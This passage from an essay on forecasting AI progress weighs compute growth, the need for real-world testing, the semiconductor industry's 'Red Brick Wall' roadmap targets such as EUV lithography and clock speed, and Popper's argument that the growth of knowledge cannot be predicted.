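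Companies may therefore be able to add agents faster than they can expand the experiments those agents need to run. If clearing an obstacle requires an experiment ten times as large as any company can run today, and computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the company has to wait about two years and five months. With 4.6-fold growth, it would wait a year and a half. Agents might also learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, which would shorten the wait further.

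Narayanan thinks the need for real-world testing also limits how fast AI can progress. Driverless cars and agents that book travel have to fail in real conditions before anyone can correct them, and people may not want to be test subjects. Faster programming doesn't shorten that process much. Narayanan accepts that he would have to reconsider if AI trained on games and simulations did well at messy real-world tasks.

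Estimates based on past projects are probably already too long for obstacles that AI can work on by itself, such as bugs in training code, but they may still be about right for obstacles that need large experiments or long trials with the public.

### Chip targets with no known solution

The semiconductor industry planned for unsolved research problems more openly than most. From 1992, American chipmakers published a roadmap of what they would need over the next 15 years, and other countries joined in 1998. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) colored a target red if nobody knew how to meet it in manufacturing. Engineers called these targets the "Red Brick Wall", and in most areas the first of them was no more than five years away.

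The red cells marked known gaps, not undiscovered obstacles, but they also showed readers that the dates were uncertain. ITRS complained that people tended to treat every number on the roadmap as a certainty, whatever its color. *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng's slide presentation on the same edition, gives another definition of a red brick: something that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

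Engineers did solve some of these problems. One was that the insulating layer inside each transistor was becoming so thin that current leaked through it. The 2001 roadmap forecast that new materials would extend the existing type of transistor for another five to ten years. In 2007, Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator that leaked much less.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography arrived more than a decade late. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on a chip, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Research on the extreme-ultraviolet version began in the mid-1980s (Yen, *EUV lithography*). In the late 1990s, the industry expected to use it by about 2005 or 2006 (Nanowerk, 2014). IRDS (2020), the successor to the 2001 roadmap, describes it as in high-volume production after being on roadmaps since 2001. Volume production began in 2019. If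 we date the forecast to 1998, the wait was 21 years instead of seven or eight, an overrun ratio of about 2.8.

Chips kept improving anyway. The industry had thought its existing 193-nanometer light couldn't print much below 100 nanometers. An insider quoted by Nanowerk compared it to making a detailed drawing with a broad brush. Companies planned to use 157-nanometer light until extreme ultraviolet was ready, but engineers found that putting water between the lens and the chip let the old light print finer patterns. This worked so well that the industry dropped the 157-nanometer plan. By early 2006, Intel was selling chips of the 65-nanometer generation, which the industry had once expected to require extreme ultraviolet.

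A forecaster who treated extreme ultraviolet lithography as a necessary step would have been right that it was difficult but wrong about how much its delay mattered. Having several routes gave the industry more than ten extra years, but it still had to solve the original problem. VerWey reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of today's most advanced AI chips depend on the technology, and that a single company, ASML, makes the machines.

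The chip industry gave up on its plans for clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. According to Kahng, the 2001 roadmap projected that it would double about every three years until 2010, and about every five years after that. Starting from roughly 2 billion cycles a second in 2001, clock speed would have reached about 16 billion in 2010, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at less than 4 billion. Faster clocks produced too much heat, so from the mid-2000s chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead.

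The 2001 roadmap has tables on power, and engineers had worried about heat for years, so heat was not an undiscovered obstacle. As with the laser experiments at the National Ignition Facility, people knew about the difficulty but underestimated its size. The change of direction helped programs that could split up their work, such as those that train neural networks, but did much less for programs that had to run one step at a time. Whether the roadmap's failure mattered therefore depended on what people wanted faster chips for.

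These are prominent cases, and a fair test of the roadmap would compare every red cell with what happened. The roadmap was a target as well as a forecast. Equipment makers used it to decide what to invest in and when, which is probably why some of its dates were met. AI companies compete on similar research problems, but they don't publish a joint list of the ones they can't solve.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

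The red cells gave dates for inventions that nobody could yet describe. The philosopher Karl Popper offered a reason to doubt that anyone can do this. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow. Since the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

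The second step is the important one. Anyone who could say exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already know it today. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated this with the wheel. If someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel, and a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker will have to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and will have invented the wheel by describing it.

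Popper thought his argument still allowed some predictions about society. Economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under given conditions. The argument applies only to events that depend on new knowledge, and the arrival of advanced AI is clearly one of them.

It rules out a complete list of future discoveries, and therefore a complete list of obstacles and their solutions. Whether it also rules out predicting dates is less clear. The wheel example works because describing the goal gives away the invention, but people can often describe a research goal without knowing how to reach it. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without being able to prove it. During that time, a forecaster could sensibly have given a probability of a proof by some year without knowing any of its steps, just as an insurer predicts how many houses will burn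 down next year without knowing which ones.

However, the insurer assumes that fires will be about as common next year as they were last year. A forecaster of research has to make the same assumption about discoveries, and Popper's argument applies to that assumption too. A new discovery can change how fast others arrive, and nobody can work out in advance exactly when that will happen. This is roughly why forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were years too late. A forecaster can assign such a change a probability, but can't derive that probability from the past record alone.

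Popper's argument is compatible with assigning probabilities to dates, but it is a good reason to keep the range wide. People who stress how little we can know about the future still forecast timing. Narayanan compares the present to the 1770s, when he thinks nobody could have predicted electricity or computers, and considers it impossible to reason usefully today about a world in which AI runs companies by itself. But he also expects the change to happen gradually over decades. That forecast covers how long the change will take, though not what it will consist of, and it depends on an assumption about the pace of discovery just as much as a forecast of 2028 does.
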